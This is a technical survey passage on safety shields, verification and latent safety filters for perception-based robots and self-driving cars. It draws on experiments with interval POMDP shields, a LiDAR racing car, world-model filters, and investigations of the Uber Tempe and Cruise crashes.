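A support-based shield treats a state with probability 0.0001 like one with probability 0.49. A shield that uses an exact belief can tell them apart, but it relies on error rates estimated from a limited number of images. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) proposes a compromise that assumes an exact model of how the system moves but uses confidence intervals for the perception errors.

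1. Pretend that perception is perfect. For each true state, list the actions that keep the system inside a chosen safe set with probability at least γ.
2. Compute a confidence interval for every entry of the perception model. For example, TaxiNet reported 211 of 1,972 right headings as left, which gives a 95% interval from about 0.094 to 0.121.
3. After each action and observation, compute a lower and an upper bound on the probability of each state, taking into account every belief that is compatible with the intervals.
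4. For each action, find the belief within these bounds that gives the lowest probability that the action is on the true state's list. Permit the action if this probability is at least a threshold β.

Scarbro and Mangal illustrate the third step with two states. The current belief gives state 1 a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, and the action doesn't change the state. The sensor then reports an observation that has a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 in state 1 and 0.2 to 0.4 in state 2. By Bayes' rule, the lowest possible new probability of state 1 is

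0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.538

and the highest is 0.6 × 0.9 / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2) ≈ 0.871. If an action is safe only in state 1, the interval shield blocks it at β = 0.6. A shield that used the midpoints of all the ranges would compute a single probability of 0.727 and permit it.

The exact set of compatible beliefs becomes too complicated to track after a few steps, so the shield keeps only bounds on each state's probability and updates them by solving a series of linear programs. These bounds also admit some beliefs that cannot occur, which can make the shield block more actions than necessary but never fewer.

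A proof about the whole run requires all the intervals to be correct at once. TaxiNet's 16 states and 16 observations give 256 intervals. They all hold with at least 95% confidence if each one misses the true rate with probability at most 0.05/256, or about 0.0002. Intervals that meet this bound are considerably wider than intervals that each have 95% confidence.

### Failing or getting stuck

Scarbro and Mangal tested their interval shield on four tasks. TaxiNet used the error counts published by Păsăreanu and colleagues. In CartPole, a cart must balance a pole, and a trained network estimates the state. Obstacle is a grid with obstacles and only three observations. Refuel is a version of the refuelling benchmark in which the policy cannot directly observe a crash or an empty tank.

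The simulations compared the interval shield with four others. The first tracks 500 sample beliefs instead of bounds, which takes less computation but may miss the worst case. The second tracks a single belief based on the estimated error rates. The third is memoryless and uses only the latest observation. The fourth is the support-based shield of Carr and colleagues. In every run, a trained neural network proposed the actions. When the shield blocked a proposal, the system took a random permitted action instead. When the shield blocked every action, the run counted as stuck.

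The table gives the percentage of runs that failed, followed by the percentage that got stuck. Each figure comes from 200 runs at the threshold with the fewest failures.

| Task (states, observations, steps) | Interval | Sampled beliefs | Single belief | Memoryless | Support-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet (16, 16, 20) | 25.5 / 21.5 | 26.5 / 26.5 | 35.5 / 15.5 | 8.5 / 91.5 | 9 / 91 |
| Obstacle (50, 3, 25) | 5.5 / 80.5 | 8.5 / 86 | 16 / 52.5 | 1 / 99 | 1 / 99 |
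| CartPole (82, 82, 15) | infeasible | 0.5 / 0 | 1.5 / 0 | 1.5 / 0 | 1.5 / 0 |
| Refuel (344, 29, 30) | infeasible | 0 / 100 | 0 / 84 | 0 / 97.5 | infeasible |

On TaxiNet, the support-based shield had no winning support, because so many misreadings are possible that the plane's support always includes positions that require different turns. The shield's guarantee therefore did not apply to these runs, and the shield stopped almost all of them immediately. In CartPole, by contrast, the observations nearly identify the state, so even the memoryless shield works well.

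The interval shield had fewer failures than the single-belief shield on both tasks where it could run, partly because more of its runs got stuck. Among runs that did not get stuck, it still had a lower failure rate, with 32% against 42% on TaxiNet and 28% against 34% on Obstacle. The memoryless shield failed in only 8.5% of TaxiNet runs, but all its other runs got stuck.

The order changes when thresholds are chosen to complete as many runs as possible. The single-belief shield then completed 63% of TaxiNet runs and the interval shield 53%. On Refuel, the memoryless shield completed 97% of runs and failed in 3%, while the single-belief shield completed 62% and failed in 0.5%. Which shield is better depends on what happens when the system stops. A taxiing plane can brake and wait for a tug, but getting stuck would be dangerous for a plane in flight.

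The advantage of intervals on TaxiNet is also less certain than it appears in the main comparison. Scarbro and Mangal selected each shield's best threshold out of nine using the same runs that they reported, which makes all the results look somewhat better than they should. In a further experiment, they varied the width of the intervals and let an optimiser choose the most harmful error rates within them. At β = 0.9, the interval shield's best result was 27% of runs failed and 19.5% stuck, compared with 29.5% failed and 0.5% stuck for the single-belief shield. With 200 runs, the difference of 2.5 percentage points in failures could be chance, but the difference in stuck runs is far too large to be.

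The amount of computation required also limits the method. One decision on TaxiNet took 83 milliseconds with the interval shield and about 9 microseconds with a single belief. Refuel has only 344 states, but it was too large for both the interval shield and the support-based shield, although Carr and colleagues had computed shields for models with thousands of states. Hiding the crash and fuel signals greatly increased the number of supports that can occur.

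### How a certificate shrinks with time

The interval shield has a proved safety bound, which holds if the intervals contain the true error rates. A permitted action is then suitable for the true state with probability at least β, and a suitable action keeps the system in the safe set with probability at least γ. The system therefore stays safe for H steps with probability at least (βγ)ᴴ. In all four tasks γ is 1, so the bound is βᴴ.

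For TaxiNet, with a threshold of β = 0.95 and 20 steps, the certified probability of avoiding failure is 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36. In simulation, the plane avoided failure in 66% of runs. With β = 0.90, the certified probability falls to 0.12, although 74.5% of runs avoided failure. On Obstacle, which has 25 steps, the certified probability is only 0.28 at β = 0.95, while 94% of runs avoided failure.

The gap exists because the proof assumes the worst permitted risk at every step. This makes the bound useless over longer periods. If a plane made one decision per second for five minutes, the bound would be 0.95³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻⁷. To certify a safety probability of 0.95 over those 300 steps, β would have to be about 0.99983. The shield would then have to block nearly every action that is unsuitable in some possible state, much like the support-based shield that stopped almost every TaxiNet run. A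 higher threshold therefore gives a stronger guarantee but causes more runs to get stuck, and only better perception improves both.

The theorem also assumes that at least one action is permitted at each step. It gives no bound on what happens to a machine that is still moving when the shield has blocked every action.

### Conformal shields

Conformal prediction is another way to handle perception errors. It replaces a classifier's single answer with a set of possible answers. Held-out data determine how large the sets must be to contain the truth at a chosen rate, such as 99%. A conformal shield permits an action only if it is safe in every state in the current set.

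The rate holds if the held-out images and the images in operation are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their statistics. A new policy can break this condition by visiting different places. Suppose the sets contain the truth for 99.9% of images near the centre line and for 90% at the edge of the taxiway. If 99% of the held-out images come from near the line, the overall rate is 99.8%, but it falls to 95% for a policy that spends half its time at the edge. An error table with a separate row for each true state avoids this problem because the rates in each row do not depend on where the policy goes. Both methods fail if the rates in each state change, for example in fog, unless the new rates still lie within the intervals.

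Scarbro and Mangal compared their shields with a conformal shield from 2025 on a version of TaxiNet with simulated images. They assumed that the distribution did not change, so the comparison did not test what happens when exchangeability fails.

| Shield | Failed | Stuck | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal, 99.5% confidence | 12.5% | 85.5% | 2% |
| Conformal, 95% confidence | 75% | 0% | 25% |
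| Interval, β = 0.90 | 32% | 46% | 22% |
| Single belief, β = 0.95 | 47% | 15% | 38% |

The conformal shield either stopped most runs or let most of them fail. Scarbro and Mangal attribute this to its lack of memory. The shield also treats all the states in a set alike, however unlikely some are.

### A limit on the risk of a whole run

The threshold β restricts each step separately, but a safety requirement usually limits the risk over a whole run. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) shows that such a limit is hard for a shield to enforce even when the state is fully observable.

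A common design, the δ-shield, blocks an action if it is much riskier than the safest one available. In one example, a policy makes two decisions, each between a safer and a riskier action. The probability of disaster is 0.1 if it chooses the safer action both times, 0.19 if it takes one risk and 0.271 if it takes both. With a limit of 0.2, the policy can acceptably take either risk but not both. A δ-shield that tolerates up to twice the minimum risk permits both, because at each decision it compares 0.19 with 0.1 and ignores the risk already taken.

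Remembering earlier choices solves this example but not the general problem. Suppose chance sends the system to one of two rooms with equal probability, each room has one safe and one fatal action, and the limit on the risk is 0.5. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one room meets the limit, while one that takes it in both has a risk of 1. When a policy chooses the fatal action in the first room, the shield cannot observe what the policy would have done in the second. If the shield blocks the action, it interferes with a policy that may have met the limit, but if it permits the fatal action in both rooms, some policies exceed the limit. Heck and colleagues prove that for every limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is an MDP in which no shield can both enforce the limit and avoid interfering with any policy that meets it. An MDP is a POMDP whose observations reveal the state, so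 the result also applies to shields for POMDPs in general.

A designer must therefore choose between always enforcing the limit and never interfering with an acceptable policy. Heck and colleagues' pessimistic shield assumes that the policy would have behaved as dangerously as possible wherever the run did not go. It enforces the limit, but in their experiments it permitted no more than a shield that allows only the safest actions. Their optimistic shield assumes the safest behaviour elsewhere, so it never interferes with an acceptable policy but allows some unacceptable ones.

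A more useful compromise starts by permitting only the safest actions, then adds choices from logs of the policy's past behaviour as long as the worst case over all permitted choices stays within the limit. The resulting shields were safe and blocked much less, though they can require large logs. The engineer may extend such a shield between runs, but extending it during a run can exceed the limit.

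### Testing a shield inside its own model

In the experiments by Carr and colleagues and by Scarbro and Mangal, the simulator ran on the same model that the shield used. Carr's shield had zero violations, which therefore confirms that the software works as the theorem requires but is not evidence that a real robot's possible transitions match the model.

Such tests still measure things that the theorems don't address, such as how often a shield blocks every action, how long each decision takes and how a trained policy performs under interference. They can also rule out a design. If a quarter of TaxiNet runs fail even when the error rates lie within the shield's intervals, an airport has no reason to try this combination of network and shield.

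Simulation is weaker evidence when failures are rare. The single-belief shield had no failures in 200 runs on Refuel, which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1.5%. A model checker could compute the rate precisely for a fixed controller if the policy, shield and model together were small enough.

Scarbro and Mangal varied the perception errors, either by drawing error rates from within the intervals or by searching for the most harmful ones. They kept the rates fixed throughout each run, so no misreading made the next one more likely. In the low-sun example, one misreading does make another more likely. After the network has reported a straight heading as left, the probability that the sun is in view is 0.107/0.304 ≈ 0.35. If the plane now heads right, the network will report "left" with that probability, which is far above the interval from 0.094 to 0.121, so the guarantee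 fails even though the interval is correct for the average image.

An engineer could test the shield in a simulator with periods of sun or fog that last for minutes and are missing from the shield's model. This would show how quickly safety deteriorates, but the result would depend on how the engineer simulated the weather.

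## Hardware tests of verified controllers and safety filters

Tests in a real corridor expose a controller to disturbances that engineers may not have thought to simulate. In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) proved that several neural networks would steer a one-tenth-scale racing car safely around a corner, then tested the same networks on the car.

### The proof

The car drives through a square circuit of corridors at up to about 2.4 metres per second. The controller's only sensor is a LiDAR scanner, which measures the distance to whatever each of its laser rays hits. Ten times a second, the network receives 21 of these distances and outputs a steering angle between −15 and 15 degrees.

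Ivanov and colleagues wrote separate models of the car's motion and the scanner's readings. The scanner model computes each reading from geometry alone. For example, if a wall is one metre away and a ray leaves at 60 degrees to the wall's perpendicular, the reading is 1/cos 60° = 2 metres. A ray that hits nothing within the scanner's 5-metre range gives a reading of 5 metres. The team trained twelve networks in this simulated corridor, six with the reinforcement learning algorithm DDPG and six with TD3, a later variant designed to make training more stable.

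A tool called Verisig takes a 20-centimetre strip of possible starting positions and computes, for each moment, a set that contains every state the car could have reached. The proof, which involves no probabilities, succeeds if no set in the first seven seconds comes within 30 centimetres of a wall. The computed sets are larger than the true ones, and the excess grows over time, so the group cut the strip into slices of 0.5 centimetres and analysed each separately. When that failed, they tried slices of 0.2 and then 0.1 centimetres.

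Verisig verified seven of the twelve networks. For four others, it had not finished after ten hours on the thinnest slices, and it crashed on the last one. It could handle at most about 40 of the 1,081 rays in a full scan.

### Reflected rays

The real corridor had the same dimensions as the model but also had reflective surfaces. Each network controlled the car for ten seven-second runs with most of these surfaces covered and ten with them uncovered. A run counted as safe if the car did not hit a wall.

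| Network | Proof attempt | Safe runs, covered | Safe runs, uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG, 64 neurons per layer, no. 1 | succeeded with 0.2 cm slices | 9/10 | 0/10 |
| DDPG, 64 neurons, no. 2 | succeeded with 0.2 cm slices | 9/10 | 2/10 |
| DDPG, 64 neurons, no. 3 | did not finish | 10/10 | 8/10 |
| DDPG, 128 neurons, no. 1 | did not finish | 10/10 | 8/10 |
| DDPG, 128 neurons, no. 2 | did not finish | 7/10 | 4/10 |
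| DDPG, 128 neurons, no. 3 | did not finish | 9/10 | 0/10 |
| TD3, five networks | succeeded with 0.5 cm slices | 46/50 | 45/50 |
| TD3, 128 neurons, no. 3 | tool crashed | 9/10 | 9/10 |

When a ray hits a shiny surface at an angle, it can bounce away instead of returning to the scanner. The scanner then detects nothing, and the network receives a reading of 5 metres even though the wall may be one metre away. Several such rays next to each other look like an opening in the wall.

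A proof that a state is unreachable still holds if the model's probabilities are wrong, but it may not hold if the model omits a possible transition. The scanner model rules out a reading of 5 metres at that position, so Verisig never checked how the network would respond to one. The fault also tends to recur, because the same surface reflects the same rays whenever the car approaches it at the same angle.

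Ivanov and colleagues confirmed this explanation by removing five rays around the corner in simulation. The first DDPG network, which had passed verification and then crashed in all ten uncovered runs, was safe in only 24% of simulated runs. Two TD3 networks were safe in 75% and 83%. The group could not train a network that coped with the missing rays.

### What the proof predicted

With the surfaces covered, the verified networks were safe in 64 of 70 runs (91%) and the others in 45 of 50 (90%). Ivanov and colleagues write that verification was strongly correlated with safe behaviour in this setting, but the verified networks were safe about as often as the others. The counts suggest that the scanner model is fairly accurate when few rays are reflected. The six crashes of verified networks show that the model was still not exact, and Ivanov and colleagues attribute them to LiDAR faults that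 they could not eliminate.

With the surfaces uncovered, the verified networks were safe in 67% of runs and the others in 58%. The training algorithm was a much better predictor, with 54 safe runs out of 60 for TD3 and 22 out of 60 for DDPG. The difficulty of the proof was also a much better predictor. The five networks that passed with the thickest slices were each safe in 9 of 10 runs, while the two that needed thinner slices were safe in 0 and 2 of 10. Ivanov and colleagues suggest that a network that needs thin slices reacts strongly to small changes in its input. However, all five networks that passed with the thickest slices were trained with TD3, so these data cannot separate the effect of this sensitivity from that of the training algorithm.

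Ten runs per network are too few to distinguish the TD3 networks, since a score of 9/10 is compatible with a true safety rate anywhere from about 56% to 99.7%. A drop from 9/10 to 0/10 is far too large to be due to chance, though, and one verified network failing this way is enough to show that the proven guarantee did not hold in the real corridor.

### Later work on the same car

Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, asked whether simulation could at least rank controllers correctly. They trained six new neural network controllers and simulated 50,000 runs of each with three scanner models: an ideal geometric model, one that drops rays, and a generative model trained on real scans. For each combination, they estimated the safety margin that 90% of runs achieve. All six controllers had a positive margin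 with the ideal model and a negative one with the other two. The best controller with the ideal model was the worst with the generative model, and the second worst became the best.

Cleaveland and colleagues also derived an upper bound on how much the risk can rise when one model replaces another, based on the distance between the car's paths under the two models. The bound held in every case but was very loose. For the best network under the learned scanner, the bound on the violation was 0.81, while the measured violation was 0.05.

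Another approach is to model the reflections and repeat the proof. In *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*, Waite, Robey and colleagues (2023) used 115 recorded runs of the 2019 car to train a classifier that predicts, from the car's position and heading, which rays will be reflected. The model sets those rays to 5 metres. They also trained a small network to clean the scans before they reach the controller. Verisig then proved that one of the TD3 networks, with this cleaner, takes the corner safely. The proof needed 8,236 slices and about 2.8 years of processor time, or a couple of weeks on a 95-core server.

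This proof covers the missing rays, but its assumptions are still shaky. The classifier Waite and colleagues used in it reproduces only 87% of whole scans correctly, even on its training data. Larger classifiers did better, but the group chose the size with Verisig's limits in mind. They had so few runs that they held none out for testing. The DDPG network that had nine safe covered runs had crashed in all ten uncovered ones, but the simulation with this classifier predicted 29% safe runs. They did not drive the car again, and the TD3 network they verified had already completed 9 of 10 runs safely without a cleaner.

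In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) stopped modelling individual rays. In their version of the car, a neural network and a filter estimate how far the car is from its intended path, and a simple controller steers left or right accordingly. The proof requires only a bound on the error of that estimate.

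1. Divide the floor into regions, since the error is much larger near the corner than in the straight.
2. For each calibration run and each region, record the largest error that occurred while the car was there.
3. In each region, choose a bound that all but a small share of these largest errors respect. The shares for all the regions must add up to 5%.
4. Let Verisig compute every state the car can reach if the error takes any value within the bound for its current region.

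If the 5% allowed failure probability is split equally among nine regions, each region's bound may fail in 0.56% of runs. If 1,000 runs visit a region, its bound is the fifth-largest of the 1,000 recorded errors. With these bounds, the car stays inside the computed sets with probability at least 95%.

Each run contributes one number per region, so the errors within a run may depend on one another in any way. The method therefore tolerates a low sun that misleads the sensor for a whole run, provided this is as common in the calibration runs as in later ones. An error table for single images fails in that case. Earlier conformal methods that bound the error by time share this advantage, and bounding it by place improved on them modestly. The best-performing partition kept the car at least 21.1 centimetres from the walls, compared with 20.0 for bounds that vary with time. Each analysis took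 roughly 200 hours. Geng and colleagues generated all 4,000 runs in simulation, so the 95% figure applies to their simulator.

No group has yet published a repeat of the 2019 experiment in the uncovered corridor using a controller verified on a model that includes reflections. Work on the car has continued mostly in simulation. For example, *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) removes three or five rays to test a run-time monitor.

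In *RL-Guided PAC-NMPC for Probabilistically-Safe Perception-Based Navigation in Unknown Environments* (2026), a different one-tenth-scale car with a noisy LiDAR scanner drove through 20 random obstacle layouts without a collision. That result is compatible with a collision rate of up to about 14%. A motion-capture system supplied the car's exact position, so the test removed much of the hidden state that a car would face in an ordinary building.

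*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) splits a robot's policy into a large model that interprets images and instructions and a small network, with two layers of 32 neurons, that picks the action. The small network receives LiDAR distances and a short summary from the large model. Its safety rules have the form "if the readings show an obstacle this close, do not move forward", and the verifier looks for regions of input where the rule holds for every possible summary. A hallucination in the large model therefore cannot break the rule in those regions. A reflected LiDAR ray can still cause a crash, because the rule allows the robot to move forward when the sensor falsely reads open space. Corsi and colleagues transferred the navigation policy to a physical robot without retraining.

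### Filters on a learned world model

There are no convenient equations for melting wax or pouring rice, so for such tasks robots can use a world model, which learns from recorded images and actions. An encoder compresses each image into a list of numbers, the latent state z. A second network predicts how z changes after each action, and a classifier ℓ(z) outputs a negative number if the situation is unsafe.

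A latent safety filter is a shield that uses such a model. One common version learns the function

Q(z, a) = min{ ℓ(z), max over a′ of Q(z′, a′) }

where z′ is the latent state after action a. Q is the lowest safety score on the way ahead if the robot takes action a now and the safest actions afterwards. When Q falls below a threshold, the filter replaces the proposed action with the safest one it knows.

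Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, tested how such filters behave when the danger is not visible to the camera. They distinguish an estimation gap, where observations do not reveal whether the robot is currently violating the safety rule, from a prediction gap, where a violation is obvious once it has happened but earlier observations do not reveal that it is coming.

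### Wax on a hotplate

Kim and colleagues created an estimation gap by having a robot arm hold a pan of wax on a hotplate. The wax must not exceed 72 °C, and its temperature can be measured with an infrared camera but not an ordinary one. They trained two world models on the same 180 recorded lifts, one with only ordinary images and the other with both ordinary and infrared images. The robot's default policy left the pan on the hotplate, so only the safety filter could prevent overheating.

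The filter with infrared lifted the pan in time in all 20 trials (95% confidence interval 80–100%), while the camera-only filter did so in only 3 of 20 (4–39%). The intervals don't overlap, so 20 trials were enough to show which filter was better on this task. The trials are weak evidence of how often camera-only filters fail on other tasks, because Kim and colleagues deliberately chose one in which the camera misses the decisive variable.

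The camera-only filter intervened, often well before the wax got too hot, but the action it chose usually left the pan on the hotplate. Its world model had not learned that lifting the pan reduces the danger, and in one recorded lift it predicted a violation that did not occur.

In a simulated version of the task, a vehicle heats up inside a hot zone, and the camera shows the damage only after the vehicle has left. A filter trained with infrared drives the vehicle out of the zone, but the camera-only filter keeps it there because, in its world model, leaving causes the damage to appear.

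### Rice in an opaque bottle

In the test of the prediction gap, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. A camera can show spilled rice but not what is inside the bottle, while a touch sensor on the robot's finger can help tell a full bottle from an empty one. This time the filter used the world model to simulate the next 16 actions and find the highest probability of a spill along the way.

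Kim and colleagues first switched off the filter's interventions and let the robot spill a full bottle 50 times. In over half of these cases, the camera-only model had given the actions that caused the spill a probability below 0.2. The model with touch made this mistake once.

### Measuring what an observation reveals

Accuracy is a poor test for an estimation gap. If the wax is too hot 10% of the time, a classifier that always answers "safe" is 90% accurate and has learned nothing from the images. Kim and colleagues therefore estimate the mutual information between an observation X and the safety label Y:

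I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the observation, and H(Y | X) is what remains afterwards. Dividing their difference, I, by H(Y) gives the share of the uncertainty that the observation removes, from 0 to 1. H(Y | X) is hard to compute directly, so it is estimated by the average log loss of a simple linear classifier trained on the encoder's output. This estimate can only be too high, so the computed share is a lower bound.

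| Input | Wax: share removed | Wax: accuracy | Rice: share removed | Rice: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 0.221 | 0.870 | 0.962 | 0.994 |
| Infrared (wax) or touch (rice) | 0.801 | 0.969 | 0.221 | 0.838 |
| Both | 0.853 | 0.979 | 0.968 | 0.995 |

For the wax, the measure separates the two cameras far more clearly than accuracy does. It does not reveal the problem with the rice, because the camera can see a spill once it has happened. Detecting a prediction gap requires a different test, in which the world model predicts 16 steps ahead from recorded data. Even on that test, the two rice models had almost equal overall scores (0.988 and 0.991 on a scale up to 1). The difference became clear only in the cases where the models disagreed, and the model with touch was right in about 75% of those.

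The wax values are based on very little data, since Kim and colleagues had 40 recordings for this test and used four of them for the final evaluation. A low value is also ambiguous, because it is a lower bound and a better classifier might extract more information from the same images.

A more basic limit is that the measure requires correct safety labels, which for the wax came from the infrared camera. An engineer who has never thought of temperature would not have these labels and could not compute the measure, so the diagnostic can only assess hidden variables that somebody already suspects.

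### Repairs and what they cost

In the wax experiment, Kim and colleagues kept the infrared camera during training and then removed it. The new world model receives only ordinary images but is trained to predict the infrared image as well. With the filter based on this model, the robot lifted the pan in all 20 trials.

The robot's camera input still removed only 0.15 of the uncertainty, so the robot could see the temperature no better than before. But its model now represented heat and the effect of lifting the pan. The original failure therefore occurred both because the camera did not measure temperature and because training a world model on its images did not require the model to represent temperature. In a hand-written POMDP, an engineer would have included temperature as a hidden variable, and the belief would have tracked it. A model that learns its own state from sensor data can easily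 omit a variable that the sensor doesn't measure.

The remaining sensing problem made the repaired filter overcautious. It lifted the pan earlier than the filter with infrared did, and at much more variable temperatures. Lifting early could not lower its score of 20 out of 20, because the default policy always overheated the wax, so every lift counted as a success. A timer set to lift the pan after a few seconds would have received the same score.

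For the rice, they kept the same world model and changed the threshold. They applied conformal prediction to the 50 recorded spills to set the threshold so that the filter should accept at most 12% of spill-causing actions. The camera-only filter then had to intervene at a predicted spill probability of 0.02, compared with 0.24 for the filter with touch. They tested each filter on 50 full and 50 empty bottles.

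| Filter | Full bottle: spilled | Empty bottle: allowed to pour |
|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 14% | 18% |
| Camera and touch | 14% | 60% |

Both filters spilled at close to the intended rate, but the camera-only filter blocked 82% of harmless pours. It treated full and empty bottles almost alike, as expected, since it cannot distinguish them. With 50 trials, the difference between 18% and 60% is very unlikely to be due to chance. Like other conformal limits, the 12% limit is not guaranteed to hold for a new pouring motion.

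### How many safe actions a filter refuses

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, November 2026) directly measures the share of safe actions a filter must refuse in order to block the hazardous ones. Mootz and colleagues sort recorded actions into cells of similar actions taken in similar latent states. If a cell contains nine safe actions and one that leads to a collision, a filter that makes one decision per cell can block the collision only by refusing all ten. The overlap is the share of all safe actions that lie in such mixed cells. Mootz and colleagues prove that a filter of this type must refuse at least that share to block every recorded hazard.

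The experiment tested the idea in a simulated maze, where a planner pushes a ball towards a goal and a block is randomly placed. The block is visible in the camera images. The experiment compared three ways of using the safety labels, with each filter calibrated to accept about 2% of hazardous actions.

| What the safety labels train | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Block hazards accepted | Reachable goals reached |
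|---|---|---|---|---|
| A classifier on top of a finished world model | 96–97% | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| The world model itself, alongside its usual training | 94–96% | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| A separate encoder for safety | 44–46% | 16% | 3% | 72% |

Filters can reject fewer safe actions than the overlap because their trained classifiers can make different decisions within a cell. Without any filter, the planner also reached 72% of the goals, but almost half of all episodes ended in a collision, compared with about 7% with the separate encoder.

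The column on block hazards shows a weakness of the calibration. The classifier on the finished world model accepted 15% of the hazards that the block caused, yet it stayed within its 2% limit over all hazards because wall hazards were more common and it could detect them from the ball's position and speed.

The refusal rates also depend on how well each classifier was trained. The same type of classifier still refused 26% of safe actions when given the simulator's full state, more than the classifier with the separate encoder refused. Mootz and colleagues used only one maze and one world model, and have not yet run the comparison on a robot.

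Their most useful tool for an engineer may be the scene pair, two scenes that differ only in where the block stands, so that the same action is safe in one and causes a collision in the other. The filter on the finished world model produced the same output for both scenes in all 600 pairs, although the images differed. The encoder had discarded information about the block that a second encoder could recover from the same images. If the images had been identical, as they are for a full and an empty opaque bottle, no encoder could have told the scenes apart, and the robot would have needed another sensor.

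## What accident and bug investigations show about violated assumptions

After a real accident, investigators have to work backwards from the damage to find the variable the robot could not observe, which the experimenter in a laboratory test usually knows already. Two accidents with self-driving cars left unusually detailed records, because the cars logged what their software computed in the last seconds before impact. These accidents show how a driving system can lose or distort information that a proof would rely on, but they are not examples of a certificate failing, because neither car had a proof based on an MDP. For systems with proofs, the best evidence comes from a search for bugs in verified server software.

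### The Tempe collision

On 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board, states that the sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never predicted her path correctly.

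The software classified each detected object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and a typical goal for its class. For example, it normally gave a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of driving along that lane. Objects classified as "other" had no goal, and the software assumed they would stay where they were. Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions and treated it as new.

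| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stays still |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stays still |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and other | switches between the two |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stays still |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | other | stays still, partly in the car's lane |
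| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

A single position does not show whether an object is moving, so after each change of class the prediction was the same for a woman walking towards the car's lane as for a stationary object at the same spot. The sensors did not cause this aliasing, because the car had already recorded the positions that would have distinguished the two cases.

Keeping those positions might not have been enough. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds, the class had stayed the same long enough for the software to use some history, but its prediction was still wrong because it predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow the lane. The NTSB also found that the software did not assign pedestrians a goal of crossing the road unless they were at a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing from a person's measured speed, but only while it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian, which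 it never did here. The crash involved a misreported variable (the class), a discarded history and a behaviour missing from the model.

The logged speeds allow a rough estimate of how the delay affected the car's ability to stop in time. The software limited how hard the car could brake and how quickly braking could build up. Within those limits, and ignoring any delay in the brakes, the car needed about 42 metres to stop at 2.6 seconds before impact, when the pedestrian was about 50 metres away. At 1.2 seconds, when the software first detected the emergency, the car needed about 40 metres and she was about 22 metres away. The software then suppressed braking for one second, as designed, to guard against false alarms. After that, it planned only a gradual slowdown, because it was designed to brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. The car hit her at about 63 km/h.

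The NTSB attributed the crash to the human operator's failure to watch the road because of her phone, rather than to any of these faults. Uber had also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The tracking rule helps explain why the car needed a human to intervene, but an attentive operator or a second braking system could still have prevented the collision.

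Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes and to account for pedestrians who cross anywhere. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new version started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. The company had changed several things at once, so the simulation does not isolate the effect of keeping the earlier positions.

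### The person under the robotaxi

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi ran over her, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath. In a filing to a state regulator, Cruise (2024) published a review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a partly redacted technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

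According to Exponent, the second movement came about as follows.

1. When the car registered a collision, the software used the last tracked positions of nearby objects to work out which side of the car had been hit.
2. The woman was so close to the car that only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane, was in view of the lidar sensors. The tracked position was wrong, and the software recorded a side impact instead of a frontal one.
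3. The software rated this side impact as less severe. It therefore chose to pull over to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop.
4. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not accept the location as a stopping place.
5. About a twentieth of a second after stopping, the car set off again. It dragged her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h.

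The software had also classified the woman only intermittently before the impact, but Exponent found that this did not affect what followed. After a collision, the software treated every object other than a vehicle as a vulnerable person. The decisive error here was in the woman's position, rather than in a changing classification as in Tempe.

Once she was under the car, the software did not represent her. Her feet and lower legs stayed visible to a side camera, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. Her body resisted the car's movement and made a wheel slip. The resulting mismatch between the wheels' rotations put the car into a "degraded state", which Cruise had defined for failures in the car's own systems, and the car stopped. Either a trapped person or a mechanical fault could cause this mismatch, but the software could interpret it only as a fault.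 Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, notes that without the stop, the car might have dragged her up to 30 metres.

Earlier, the software had compared the predicted paths of the Nissan and the pedestrian with the taxi's own path, but it had not considered that they might collide with each other. Its model of the street also omitted that possibility, much as the model used to verify the racing car omitted reflected laser rays.

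A shield based on the belief support could have prevented the dragging if its model had allowed for a person hidden from the lidar. "Person under the car" would then have remained a possible state after the impact, and the shield would have blocked any movement. Koopman recommends a similar rule, that the car should not move until the position of every vulnerable road user is unambiguous. He also suggests a brief wait for remote staff to assess the scene. However, a stationary car can block traffic, and the public had already criticised Cruise for this.

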